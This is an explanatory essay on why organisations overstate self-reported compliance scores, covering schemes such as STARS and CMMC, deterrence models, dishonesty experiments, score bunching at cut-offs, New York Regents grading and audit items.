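# Self-reported compliance scores: why organisations overstate them and what keeps them honest

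## How graded self-assessment works

In graded self-assessment, an organisation rates itself against published criteria and reports the result. The scheme then awards it a tier, such as a star rating or certification level, based on that report. Governments and industry bodies use the method to compare many organisations when they cannot send an inspector to each. The organisation normally supports its grade with records that it creates, keeps and selects itself.

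The schemes cover very different subjects. Families in the United States can look up a nursing home's stars in the *Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health insurance agency. The stars are based partly on figures that the homes themselves submit to CMS. The US Department of Defense has suppliers score their own cybersecurity before they can win certain contracts. The leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how each company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Under these frameworks, the company itself judges whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

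### The parts of a scheme

A graded self-assessment starts with a set of criteria. The Sustainability Tracking, Assessment & Rating System (STARS) is a voluntary scheme for universities, run by the Association for the Advancement of Sustainability in Higher Education (AASHE). AASHE's *STARS Technical Manual* (2024) lists criteria that range across teaching, research, buildings and investments. Each carries points, such as up to 16 for greenhouse gas emissions and one for coordinating sustainability work across the campus. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) applies 110 security requirements to suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

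An organisation also largely decides for itself what the criteria apply to. A university may leave its hospital out of a STARS report as long as it discloses the omission and claims no points for the hospital's programmes. A defence supplier identifies which of its computer systems handle the protected information, and the assessment covers those systems.

A scoring rule then turns the answers into a number. A university's STARS score is the percentage of available points that it earns, plus up to ten bonus points for unusual initiatives. The available points exclude credits that do not apply to the university, which can raise its score. A university with 60 points out of 100 scores 60, but if unearned credits worth 10 points do not apply, it has 60 out of 90 and scores 66.7. Under the defence rule, a supplier starts at 110 and loses five, three or one point for each requirement that it fails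 to meet. The heaviest deductions are for gaps that could let an intruder exploit the network or steal data, and a badly protected firm can finish below zero. A requirement that does not apply counts as met.

Cut-offs divide the scores into tiers. STARS awards Bronze at 25, Silver at 45, Gold at 65 and Platinum at 85, so a university on 64 gets Silver, while universities on 65 and 84 both get Gold. In the defence scheme, a score of 110 gives final status. A score of 88 (80 percent) can give conditional status, with 180 days to fix what is missing, but a supplier may postpone only one-point requirements, with an exception for encryption. A firm that misses a single five-point requirement scores 105 and gets no status. SPRS's *CMMC Quick Entry Guide* (2025), the instructions for the database where suppliers enter their results, states that this applies "regardless of score". A firm with 22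 one-point gaps scores 88 and may bid, provided none of the 22 is on a short list of requirements that cannot be postponed.

Next the organisation gathers its evidence. A defence supplier can count a requirement as met only on evidence in final form, which rules out drafts, working papers and unapproved policies. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 1 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a law firm's guide to the lowest level of the scheme, suppliers must also keep the records of each assessment for six years in case of a later audit. These rules improve the quality of the documents, but the firm that wants the points still writes the policy, chooses which logs to print and files both.

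A senior official then puts their name to the report, but what this commits them to varies widely. A university seeking a STARS score submits a letter from its president or another high-ranking executive. The letter may simply describe the university's commitment to sustainability, and the university can often reuse it for a later submission. A defence supplier's senior official attests each year that the firm has implemented every applicable requirement and will maintain it. AASHE's staff also review each scored STARS report before publishing it. A university that doesn't want a score can skip both the letter and the review.

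The relying party is whoever acts on the score. For nursing homes, that means residents and their families, and for defence suppliers, government contracting officers and larger contractors looking for subcontractors. Sierra Magazine and the Princeton Review use universities' STARS data to pick out leading sustainable colleges, according to EAUC, a British sustainability association for universities. AASHE publishes each university's report along with its rating. The Department of Defense has no plans to release the supplier scores it collects, on the ground that they might help an attacker, so outside critics cannot see them either.

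Each tier carries a reward. A STARS rating brings a university three years of public recognition, and a defence supplier can receive a contract only if it has the status that contract requires.

### Why organisations grade themselves

The plainest reason for self-assessment is that it costs less. The Department of Defense estimated that a small firm would spend $37,196 over three years if it assessed itself against the 110 requirements, and $104,670 if it hired an outside assessor. The assessor's fee accounts for $31,234 of the difference, which is less than half. The remaining $36,240 or so pays for the extra hours that the firm's director and IT consultants spend preparing for and taking part in the assessment.

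Some of those hours go to teaching an outside assessor how the network fits together, which exceptions exist and who approved them. The people who run the network already know this, and they may also know of weaknesses that no document records. A self-assessment could therefore be the best-informed assessment available, if the people who write it have reason to use what they know.

Self-assessment is also quicker, because a firm can do it whenever it likes, while the Department's assessment centre typically starts planning and scheduling three to six months before a visit. There are also too few assessors. In 2024 the Department counted more than 220,000 companies in its supply base and conceded that it lacked the capacity to assess them; its centre had by then assessed 357 entities. Private assessors were supposed to take on much of the work. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC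 Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, reported that 92 assessor firms were authorised in December 2025, for approximately 80,000 suppliers that needed certification. As a certificate lasts three years, each assessor firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

Scheme operators respond by limiting outside checks. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the defence scheme's three levels, which are based on how sensitive a supplier's information is. Suppliers with only basic contract information assess themselves. Those with more sensitive information either assess themselves or hire an accredited assessor, depending on whether the information relates to defence. Government staff assess the few that hold the most critical material. Even this division has been hard to maintain.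 In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the phase that would have introduced outside certification, citing cost and burden, but left the self-assessments in force, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

### Four ways to report 70

A hypothetical pump manufacturer's largest customer buys only from suppliers in the upper tier of a security rating, which requires a score of at least 70 out of 100. The scheme has 20 criteria worth five points each. A competent, disinterested assessor with all the evidence would find that the firm meets 12 of them, so its true score is 60. Two of the unmet criteria look achievable. One requires the firm to restore data from its backups at least once every twelve months, and the other requires it to train all staff who handle customers' files. A year later, the firm reports a score of 70.

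The firm may have improved. Its technicians rebuilt the main systems from backup, found that two would not start, fixed those, and trained everyone who opens customer files. The firm deserves its score of 70, and a failed server would do it less harm than before.

A firm can also score well by putting effort only into what the scheme measures. Once a year, for example, a technician might restore one small folder from backup and the staff might click through a ten-minute training video. If the criteria ask only for a restore and for training, the assessor has to award the ten points, even though the firm could still lose a month of orders when its main server fails.

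Honest mistakes produce the same number. The office manager who fills in the form takes "staff who handle customers' files" to mean office staff, forgets the workshop, and counts a restore from fourteen months ago. Such mistakes are ordinary. In its advice to universities, AASHE warns of data from outside the permitted period, "yes" answers with nothing to support them, and outlying figures, which may reflect exemplary performance but are "quite frequently" a mistake or miscalculation. AASHE offers a bonus point to universities that have an outsider review the report before submission. In a pilot, universities that completed such a review had fewer problems when AASHE's staff checked their reports, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

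Last, the manager may know perfectly well that nobody restored anything, and write a log for a restore that never happened.

*Validity Concerns about Self-Reported Surveys on Rule Compliance*, a 2021 handbook chapter, divides the ways self-reports go wrong into misinformation, misunderstanding and misleading. A manager who has the wrong date for the last restore is misinformed, one who misreads "staff" has misunderstood, and one who forges the log is misleading. Real cases can be harder to classify. For example, a manager who suspects that the last restore was too long ago and decides not to look up the date is somewhere between error and falsehood.

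Score inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the score a competent, disinterested assessor would give on full evidence. The following example applies this definition to the pump maker.

| How the firm came to report 70 | Score on full evidence | Score inflation | Actual security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 70 | 0 | Better |
| Effort only on what the scheme measures | 70 | 0 | Hardly changed |
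| Honest error | 60 | 10 | Unchanged |
| Deliberate falsehood | 60 | 10 | Unchanged |

The definition does not include intent, which matters a great deal when deciding on a punishment, but a customer who relies on the score is equally exposed whether the manager lied or misread the form. Small gaps need some caution because the Department of Defense lets assessors judge whether the evidence for a requirement is sufficient, and competent assessors do not always agree. A difference of a point or two may reflect only that disagreement.

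Researchers on school testing define score inflation more broadly. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational measurement, told Education Week (2008) that pupils who improve on familiar test material but not on unfamiliar material have inflated scores, even if every answer is their own. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton proposed a way to separate meaningful gains from inflated ones and used it to classify forms of test preparation. By their definition, the firm that restores one small folder has also inflated its score. The argument for the broader definition is that a test, like a list of security criteria, only samples what people care about, so a gain confined to the sample misleads anyone who takes it for the whole. The narrower definition has the practical advantage of separating faults in the report, which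 a second assessor could correct, from faults in the criteria, which would remain if the second assessor used the same list.

An average score shows none of this. It equals the average true score plus the average reporting error, and a scheme that collects only reports cannot separate the two. Suppose 100 firms like the pump maker all start at a true 60 and a year later report an average of 64. That average could come from 40 firms reporting 70, whether they rebuilt their systems, restored a folder, misread the form or forged a log. It could also come from 80 firms that each met one more criterion and honestly reported 65. Individual scores can be wrong even when the average is accurate. If 20 firms overstate by ten points and 20 understate by ten, the average stays at 60, but 20 firms hold a tier they have not earned.

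This difficulty was central to a dispute over American school tests in the 1980s. As Phelps recounts, the physician John Cannell found that every US state that gave nationally normed tests reported an average above the national one. Cannell blamed cheating by educators and lax security. Others blamed high stakes, which they said drove teachers to teach to the test, but Phelps objects that these tests had no stakes. The result would be a mathematical impossibility, as Phelps calls it, only if the national average came from the same pupils. If that average was fixed on an earlier sample, real improvement could in principle have lifted every state above it. The averages were therefore consistent with cheating, teaching to the test or real improvement.

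Scheme operators still have to act on averages. Every six months, CMS raises the rating thresholds in one part of the nursing home scheme by half the previous cycle's rate of improvement, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. Under the same policy, a four-point rise in the pump makers' average would move their cut-off from 70 to 72. If forged logs produced that rise, a firm that rebuilt its systems and truthfully reports 70 would now fall short, while a firm that forged its way to 70 could pass again by forging more records.

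## When overstating a score pays

The pump manufacturer has a true score of 60 and a customer that insists on 70. Suppose that the customer is worth $100,000 a year in profit, and that the manager could forge the missing records in an afternoon. If the owner cared only about money, three quantities would settle the matter: the gain from overstating the score (G), the chance that someone finds out (p) and everything the firm would then lose (L). Overstating brings in G for certain and costs L with probability p, so on average the firm comes out ahead by G − p × L. A purely self-interested firm therefore reports honestly when

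p × L ≥ G.

The gain is often one of the things the firm loses. If discovery costs it the contract and a fine F on top, then L equals G + F and the condition becomes p × (G + F) ≥ G. Dividing both sides by G + F gives the lowest chance of discovery that keeps the firm honest:

p ≥ G / (G + F).

For the pump maker, with G at $100,000, the formula gives these values.

| Fine on top of the lost contract | Total loss if discovered | Lowest chance of discovery that keeps the firm honest |
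|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 100% |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| $400,000 | $500,000 | 20% |
| $1,900,000 | $2,000,000 | 5% |

In the first row, the customer's only response to a forgery is to cancel the contract. The firm then ends up where an honest 60 would have left it, so forgery pays unless discovery is certain. The same is true of a voluntary scheme that can only withdraw a rating, apart from any damage to the firm's reputation. The last row assumes the firm has $2 million to lose, which a small manufacturer may not. If losing $500,000 would bankrupt the firm, a larger fine adds nothing to L, and the chance of discovery still has to be 20 percent to deter forgery.

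The chance of discovery, p, is usually lower than the chance of an audit. If the customer checks one report in ten and its auditors recognise a forged log half the time, p is 5 percent, plus the chance that an employee reveals the forgery. The customer can raise p without paying for more audits by choosing carefully which reports to check.

The gain from lying also depends on what the firm could earn honestly. Suppose that proper backups and training would cost $30,000. The firm could then reach a true 70 and keep $70,000 of the $100,000, so forging the records would gain it only $30,000 more. With a total loss of $500,000, a 6 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter forgery, compared with 20 percent before. Making compliance cheaper can therefore partly replace audits and fines.

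### Fines on what a firm admits

A firm that reports on itself decides both how far to comply and how much to admit. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm’s Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled both decisions for a firm that measures its own pollution. US law at the time allowed fines for exceeding a pollution limit and separate fines, of up to $10,000, for falsifying the monitoring records. Some firms did report their own violations, and Harford quotes an earlier suggestion that they did so because the penalty for false records was far greater than the penalty for the pollution.

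In the model, the firm always pays a fine on any excess pollution it admits. If it reports less than it emits, it may avoid the fine on the hidden amount, but if the regulator discovers that amount, the firm must pay both the fine and a further penalty for the false report.

The main result is easiest to see when the fine is a fixed amount t for each tonne over the limit s. Let w be the tonnes the firm emits and u the tonnes it hides, so that it reports w − u. Holding emissions down to w costs C(w), the chance of discovery is p(u), and the penalty for hiding u tonnes is H(u). The firm's expected cost is

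C(w) + t(w − u − s) + p(u)[H(u) + tu].

Moving the terms around gives

[C(w) + t(w − s)] + [p(u)(H(u) + tu) − tu].

The first bracket contains only the firm's emissions and the second only the amount it hides, so the firm can minimise each separately. It cuts emissions until removing another tonne would cost more than t. The chance of discovery and the penalty for false reports appear only in the second bracket, so they affect what the firm reports but not how much it emits.

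This is because the firm can always report one more tonne and pay t. So it will never spend more than t to remove a tonne, and it will always remove a tonne that costs less than t, however much it is already hiding.

As an example, an invented factory emits 100 tonnes without controls and has a limit of 10. Removing the first tonne costs $2, the second $4 and so on, so the fiftieth costs $100. If the fine is $100 for each tonne over the limit, the factory removes 50 tonnes and emits the other 50. The penalty for hiding u tonnes is $10 × u². If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, hiding another tonne saves $80 on average and adds 4u dollars to the expected penalty, so the factory hides 20 tonnes. The other rows come from the same calculation.

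| Fine per tonne | Chance of discovery | Tonnes emitted | Tonnes reported | Tonnes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| $100 | 50% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| $120 | 20% | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| $100 | 4% | 73 | 10 | 63 |
| $100 | 2% | 84 | 10 | 74 |

Raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent makes the report far more accurate but doesn't reduce emissions. Raising the fine to $120 cuts emissions by a fifth, but the factory hides more of them because every tonne it admits costs more. Harford found the same conflict in the general model with a constant fine per tonne: a heavier fine on violations reduces pollution but encourages under-reporting. One response is to reduce penalties for firms that confess.

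In the last two rows, enforcement does affect emissions. Once the chance of discovery falls below about 11 percent, this factory reports no emissions over the limit. The last tonne it emits is then unreported, so its expected cost depends on the chance of discovery. Halving that chance from 4 to 2 percent raises emissions by about 11 tonnes.

The separation also fails when the fine per tonne is not constant. The firm then cuts emissions until removing another tonne costs as much as a weighted average of two fine rates, the rate at its true level of pollution (with weight p) and the rate at its reported level (with weight 1 − p). If the rate rises with the size of the violation, stricter enforcement of honest reporting ordinarily reduces pollution too. The one exception Harford found is that a heavier penalty for false reports can increase pollution when the chance of discovery depends strongly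 on how much a firm hides. The firm then hides less, which makes discovery less likely, so it is less likely to pay the higher rate that applies to its true emissions.

The model applies to self-assessment because, as Harford points out, it also works when the law regulates a firm's effort. Actual, reported and required effort replace the tonnes. For a supplier that scores its own security, the certain fine is whatever it loses by admitting that it has not met a requirement. In the US defence scheme that loss varies widely, since a supplier can usually fix a one-point gap later but gets no status with a five-point one. A supplier with a five-point gap that falsely reports a perfect 110 has admitted nothing, like the factory in the last two rows. A better chance of discovery should improve such suppliers' security as well as the accuracy of their reports.

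All of this depends on what the firm's managers believe about the chance of discovery and the penalties. Harford notes that these beliefs may vary a good deal between firms, and that a regulator probably has an interest in persuading firms that the expected penalties are higher than they are.

### How much people lie when nobody can check

When there is no chance of discovery, p × L is zero, and the condition predicts that everyone who can gain by lying will lie as much as possible. Economists and psychologists have tested this many times with a die-rolling experiment. A participant rolls a die in private, tells the experimenter the number and receives more money for some numbers than for others. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but if everyone in a large group is honest, each number should make up about a sixth of the reports.

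*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. The data cover 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest came from representative samples or specific groups such as bankers and nuns. On a scale where 0 is the average payment from honest reporting and 1 is the payment if everyone claimed the best outcome, the average report was 0.23. Participants therefore gave up about three-quarters of the extra money they could have made by lying.

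The size of the gain made little difference. The most that a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average by at most 0.005, with one analysis showing a decrease. This is hard to reconcile with a condition that depends so heavily on G, although $50 is far less than the pump maker's $100,000. People who lied often claimed less than the maximum. In experiments with six outcomes, participants reported the second-best outcome more often than it would occur by chance.

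Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for one of two results. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws in the urn from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely claimed one rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming a high-paying draw looks more believable when such draws are common. In another experiment, people lied less when the experimenter could see the true draw, even though lying carried no penalty. Changing participants' beliefs about how much others lied had no detectable effect. Of the many explanations the researchers compared, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest fitted all the results.

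A small change to the condition allows for this. Let k be the amount of money that would just persuade a person to tell a particular lie if nobody could ever find out. That person reports honestly when

p × L + k ≥ G.

A person with a large enough k reports honestly even if nobody ever checks. But k differs from person to person, and a high average k helps a rating scheme little. Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers have a true score of 70 and the other 80 have a true score of 60. If a quarter of those 80 falsely report 70, half of the 40 suppliers in the upper tier do not belong there, even though three-quarters of the suppliers with a reason to lie told the truth. A customer who buys only from that tier deals with all of the liars and none of the firms that honestly reported 60.

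As in the urn experiment, a false claim to the upper tier may attract less suspicion when most suppliers are already in it, so the temptation to overstate could grow as a scheme succeeds. This is an extrapolation, and suppliers may behave differently from the experiment's participants.

### Lying in groups

An organisation often decides its score in a meeting, where people can talk each other into or out of overstating it. In *I Lie?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2016) tested how talking affects lying, using 273 participants at a laboratory in Munich. Each participant watched a video of a die roll and was paid according to the number they reported. Reporting a five earned the most, €10, and reporting a six earned nothing. The experimenters knew which video each person had seen, so they could identify every lie, but they did not punish any.

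Everyone first reported alone, and 31 to 41 percent lied, depending on the treatment. In the second round, some participants reported alone again, and 61.5 percent of them lied. Others watched the video in groups of three and could discuss it in an anonymous online chat before each entered a number. In these groups, 89.7 percent lied when all three members had to enter the same number to earn anything, and 86.3 percent lied when each member's payment depended only on their own entry. The need to agree and the chance to benefit others therefore explain little of the increase.

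The group chat seems to account for most of the increase in lying. Four assistants who did not know the purpose of the study read the chats and found arguments for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and arguments for honesty in 19. Group members also came to think other people were less honest. Their estimate of the share of participants in an earlier experiment who had claimed the top payment rose by more than 30 percentage points, compared with about 13 points among those who had worked alone. Even in groups where all three members had reported truthfully in the first round, most lied after the chat, although some had rolled a five in the first round and so had nothing to gain by lying.

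Participants lied less when their chats included arguments for honesty. Since they chose what to write, this may only mean that honest people argued for honesty, but it is also possible that one firm objection in a meeting makes a difference.

Two things limit how far the experiment applies to a compliance team. First, the gap had shrunk by the third round, when everyone reported alone again. In that round, 71.8 percent of those who had always been alone lied, against 82.1 and 84.6 percent of those who had been in groups, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Individuals may have learned to do by themselves, with practice, some of what the groups did in one conversation. Second, as Kocher and colleagues acknowledge, the participants were anonymous students in small groups, with no boss, no shared future and no fine to fear. A compliance team may contain a lawyer whose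 job is to object, or a director whose bonus depends on the result.

### Signatures and oaths

If people want to be honest and to look honest, reminding them at the right moment might help. A 2012 paper by Shu and four colleagues appeared to show that it did, at almost no cost. In the first experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Some signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of the form, before filling it in, and others signed at the bottom. The paper reported that 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their results, against 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. It also described a field study with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, in which those who signed at the top declared about 2,400 more miles of driving.

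Governments tried out the idea, and other researchers cited the paper hundreds of times. But Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect in any of them. All five of the original researchers took part in the last study, which repeated the original paper's first experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. It was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect a seventh of the size originally reported, and 56 percent of its comparison group cheated, so there was plenty of dishonesty for the signature to prevent. A British local authority had also compared signing at the beginning and at the end of a real form and found no significant difference.

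The insurance data turned out to be fabricated. Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published an analysis in 2021 with a group of anonymous researchers. The customers' mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, with none above that, which real driving does not produce. People often round a mileage when they write it down, but the later set of readings showed no rounding. Half of the earlier readings were near copies of the other half, in a different font. The analysis could not establish who had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by Mazar (2023), one of the paper's co-authors.

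*Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, by Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), later alleged that someone had also tampered with the data from the first experiment, by moving participants from one condition to another. Francesca Gino, the co-author who handled that experiment, disputes this and denies misconduct. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigating four papers. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, by Chavez (2026), reports that in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against the university without deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one of those claims, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, by Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026). The failed replications used their own data, so the case against relying on the position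 of a signature does not depend on how this dispute ends.

Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. In *Collective Honesty?*, a small laboratory study, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. With so few people, the difference would have disappeared if a handful had chosen differently.

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* provides much better evidence. It tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in a tax game played for money. Ten oaths raised compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best, so whoever writes a scheme's declaration cannot assume it will be effective.

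### When the gain, the signature and the penalty fall on different people

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who knows the truth also makes the report and receives the money. At the pump maker, the owner receives the profit, the office manager fills in the form, a technician keeps the backup log and a director signs. Each of them has a different G, L and k.

Suppose that the chance of discovery is 10 percent and that the firm would then lose $500,000. Its expected loss is $50,000, so on money alone the owner wants the false 70. The office manager would receive a $1,000 bonus for it but would lose a job worth $50,000 if the forgery were discovered. Her expected loss is $5,000, so she is better off refusing. The owner can change that by raising the bonus to $10,000, which still leaves the firm $40,000 ahead on average, or by making it clear that she would also lose her job for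 reporting an honest 60. A manager who strongly dislikes lying might refuse even then, but the honesty of most employees gives little protection, because the owner can give the form to someone else and needs only one person who is willing.

An employee may also want to overstate the score when the owner does not. At a 30 percent chance of discovery, the firm's expected loss is $150,000, so the owner would much rather report 60. A sales manager who stands to earn a $10,000 commission on the contract, and expects to leave before any audit, has almost nothing to lose and may forge the log anyway. A larger fine on the firm will not deter the manager directly, but it gives the owner more reason to check the log before the report goes out. The US pollution laws that Harford describes also allowed prison terms for the individuals responsible, which puts part of the loss on the person who decides.

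A signature has the same difficulty. Participants in the 2012 experiment signed a declaration that was true "to the best of my knowledge and belief", and they knew exactly what they had earned. A director who signs a security report has probably never restored a backup. If the technician forged the log and told nobody, the director can sign honestly and the score will still be wrong, however well the oath is worded. A director who suspects something has a reason not to ask. If the technician also signed the restore log, at least one signature would come from someone who knows whether the restore took place.

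## How cut-offs and vague criteria move scores

The pump manufacturer's customer is worth $100,000 a year to a firm that scores at least 70 and nothing to a firm that scores less. If the scheme scored in single points, claiming one extra point would win the contract for a firm with a true score of 69 but gain nothing for a firm with a true score of 61.

The expected cost of overstating determines how far below the cut-off a firm can be and still gain from it. Suppose that each forged point adds two percentage points to the chance of discovery and that discovery would cost the firm $500,000. Each forged point then adds $10,000 to the expected cost. A firm on 69 would face an expected cost of $10,000 for a gain of $100,000. A firm on 61 would have to forge nine points, at an expected cost of $90,000, and would still come out slightly ahead. A firm on 60 would break even, and a firm on 50 would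 expect to lose $100,000. No firm has a reason to inflate its score beyond 70, because 71 wins the same contract. If some firms between 61 and 69 overstate their scores, the scheme will receive too few reports in that range and too many at exactly 70. Economists use the term bunching for an excess of reported scores just on the favourable side of a cut-off.

### How to measure bunching

An analyst can use the rest of the scale to estimate how many firms would have reported 70 if every firm had been honest. In an invented scheme with 3,000 firms, the analyst counts the reports at each score, sets aside the counts from 61 to 70, and fits a smooth curve to the others. Continuing the curve across the gap gives the number of reports to expect there. Suppose it predicts 40 firms at each score, which makes 360 from 61 to 69 and 40 at exactly 70.

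The scheme received 225 reports between 61 and 69, which is 135 fewer than expected, and 171 reports of exactly 70, which is 131 more than expected. If firms moved from just below the cut-off to just reaching it, these two differences should be about equal. Their average, 133, is the estimate of how many firms moved. That is 37 percent of the firms expected to score between 61 and 69, and a little over 4 percent of all firms.

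Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) applied essentially this method to New York school exams in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, using a sixth-degree polynomial as the smooth curve. They acknowledge that the method can detect only the extra inflation around a cut-off. If all 3,000 firms added five points to their scores, the whole curve would shift towards higher scores but stay smooth, and the analyst would detect no inflation.

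Bunching can also have innocent causes. A firm on 67 may train its remaining staff, reach a true 70 and stop there because further work earns nothing. The counts then look the same as if it had forged the training records. Some totals also come up more often because of how scores are calculated. On New York's biology exam of June 2004, two different raw marks converted to a final score of 77, and 1,820 papers received it, compared with 915 on 76 and 917 on 78. Organisations that fall short may also try again until they pass. Pupils can do the same with exams, so Dee and colleagues counted only each pupil's first attempt. In a voluntary scheme, firms below the cut-off may decide not to report at all. This leaves a gap below 70 without adding anything at 70, so the reports missing below the cut-off will outnumber the extra ones at it.

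Even honest checking can cause bunching if people check only the disappointing results. In England's national school tests, markers used to recheck every paper that fell three points or less below a pass mark, but not papers just above it, according to IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement*. This corrected marking errors that had wrongly failed pupils but not those that had wrongly passed them. Officials abolished the practice in 2008, after concluding that it had boosted thousands of scores and overstated school standards for more than two decades. An office manager may do the same without meaning to deceive anyone, by rechecking the answers after a total of 69 but submitting a total of 70 straight away.

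### Teachers who graded their own school's exams

Pupils in New York State take the Regents exams to finish high school. Between 2004 and 2010 they needed at least 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma. A score of 55 was enough for a lower diploma, which the state was phasing out. Teachers at the pupil's own school graded the papers, and in maths and science they had to re-score any paper that first got between 60 and 64.

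Dee and colleagues examined 1,629,910 core exams taken by 514,632 pupils in New York City. They estimate that teachers raised 43.9 percent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6 percent of all the exams.

Several details count against the innocent explanations. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that converted marks into final scores. In maths and science, almost all of the surplus papers had exactly 55 or 65, but fair correction of marking errors would have raised some of them above those scores. Tests for younger pupils in the city also had important cut-offs, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

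Two later rule changes worked almost like an experiment. Newspapers reported on the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state banned schools from re-scoring papers that had just failed. In 2012 some of the city's schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the papers at central locations. By June 2013 every school in the city had switched to central grading. The table gives the estimated share of papers just short of the cut-off at 65 that graders raised over it.

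| June exams | Who graded, and under what rule | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with re-scoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Pilot schools centrally, others as in 2011 | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | All schools centrally | None | None |

The ban on re-scoring removed most of the manipulation, and central grading by outside graders removed the rest. The 0.4 percent in the pilot schools was not statistically different from zero. But central grading came after the publicity and the ban, so the results cannot show what it would have achieved alone.

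The teachers do not seem to have done it for money or for their school's reputation. In a randomised experiment, schools that were paid for better results manipulated 41.3 percent of near-misses, compared with 44.2 percent at the other schools. Manipulation was about as common at schools the city rated D or F as at those it rated A or B, and it was more common before the modern system of school ratings began than after. Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. This motive is harder to deter than greed, because a fine or a smaller bonus does not change what the pupil stands to gain.

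Manipulation at 55 declined as the lower diploma disappeared, and Dee and colleagues think the lower stakes were probably the reason. Having a score lifted raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Pupils who passed this way missed the extra study that a retake would have required. A supplier whose score reaches its tier before the work is done may likewise lose its main reason to finish it.

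### Test questions that detect coaching

Outside graders can correct a false report, but they cannot remove inflation in the broader sense that school-testing researchers use. If a maths test always asks for the area of a rectangle, a teacher can drill the class on rectangles, and an honest grader has to mark their answers correct.

Researchers usually check whether pupils have learned the test rather than the subject by comparing scores on a high-stakes test with scores on a lower-stakes one. If scores rise only on the high-stakes test, pupils have probably learned the test. The comparison is imperfect because pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed placing audit items inside the high-stakes test. An audit item covers the same material in a form that teachers are unlikely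 to have coached pupils for, such as finding the area of an L-shaped room. Pupils who do much worse on the audit items than on the familiar ones have probably had narrow preparation.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) reported the first three trials of using audit items to detect score inflation in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They used maths tests in three school grades where earlier work had found inflation, so they knew what the items should detect. The items performed as expected in many cases, even though the design was severely biased towards underestimating inflation.

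A security scheme could copy this by asking every firm to run its usual yearly restore and also to rebuild one server named on the day. The pump maker that restores only a small folder would probably fail. But someone other than the firm would have to watch, as happens when pupils answer audit items, because a firm that grades itself can report success on the surprise rebuild as easily as on the usual restore.

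### When a higher tier costs money

In the cases so far, organisations have always benefited from a higher tier. When a higher tier brings burdens instead, an organisation gains by placing itself too low. A frontier AI developer can be in this position, since a model in a higher capability tier needs stronger safeguards. The best evidence of this incentive comes from banks.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called equity capital, which absorbs losses. Riskier loans need more of it. Basel II, an international standard that Germany introduced in 2007, lets large banks calculate the risk with their own models. A bank that reports a lower chance of default can make the same loan with less capital. Such a report is hard to prove wrong for any single loan, because borrowers usually repay whether their chance of default is 1 percent or 3 percent.

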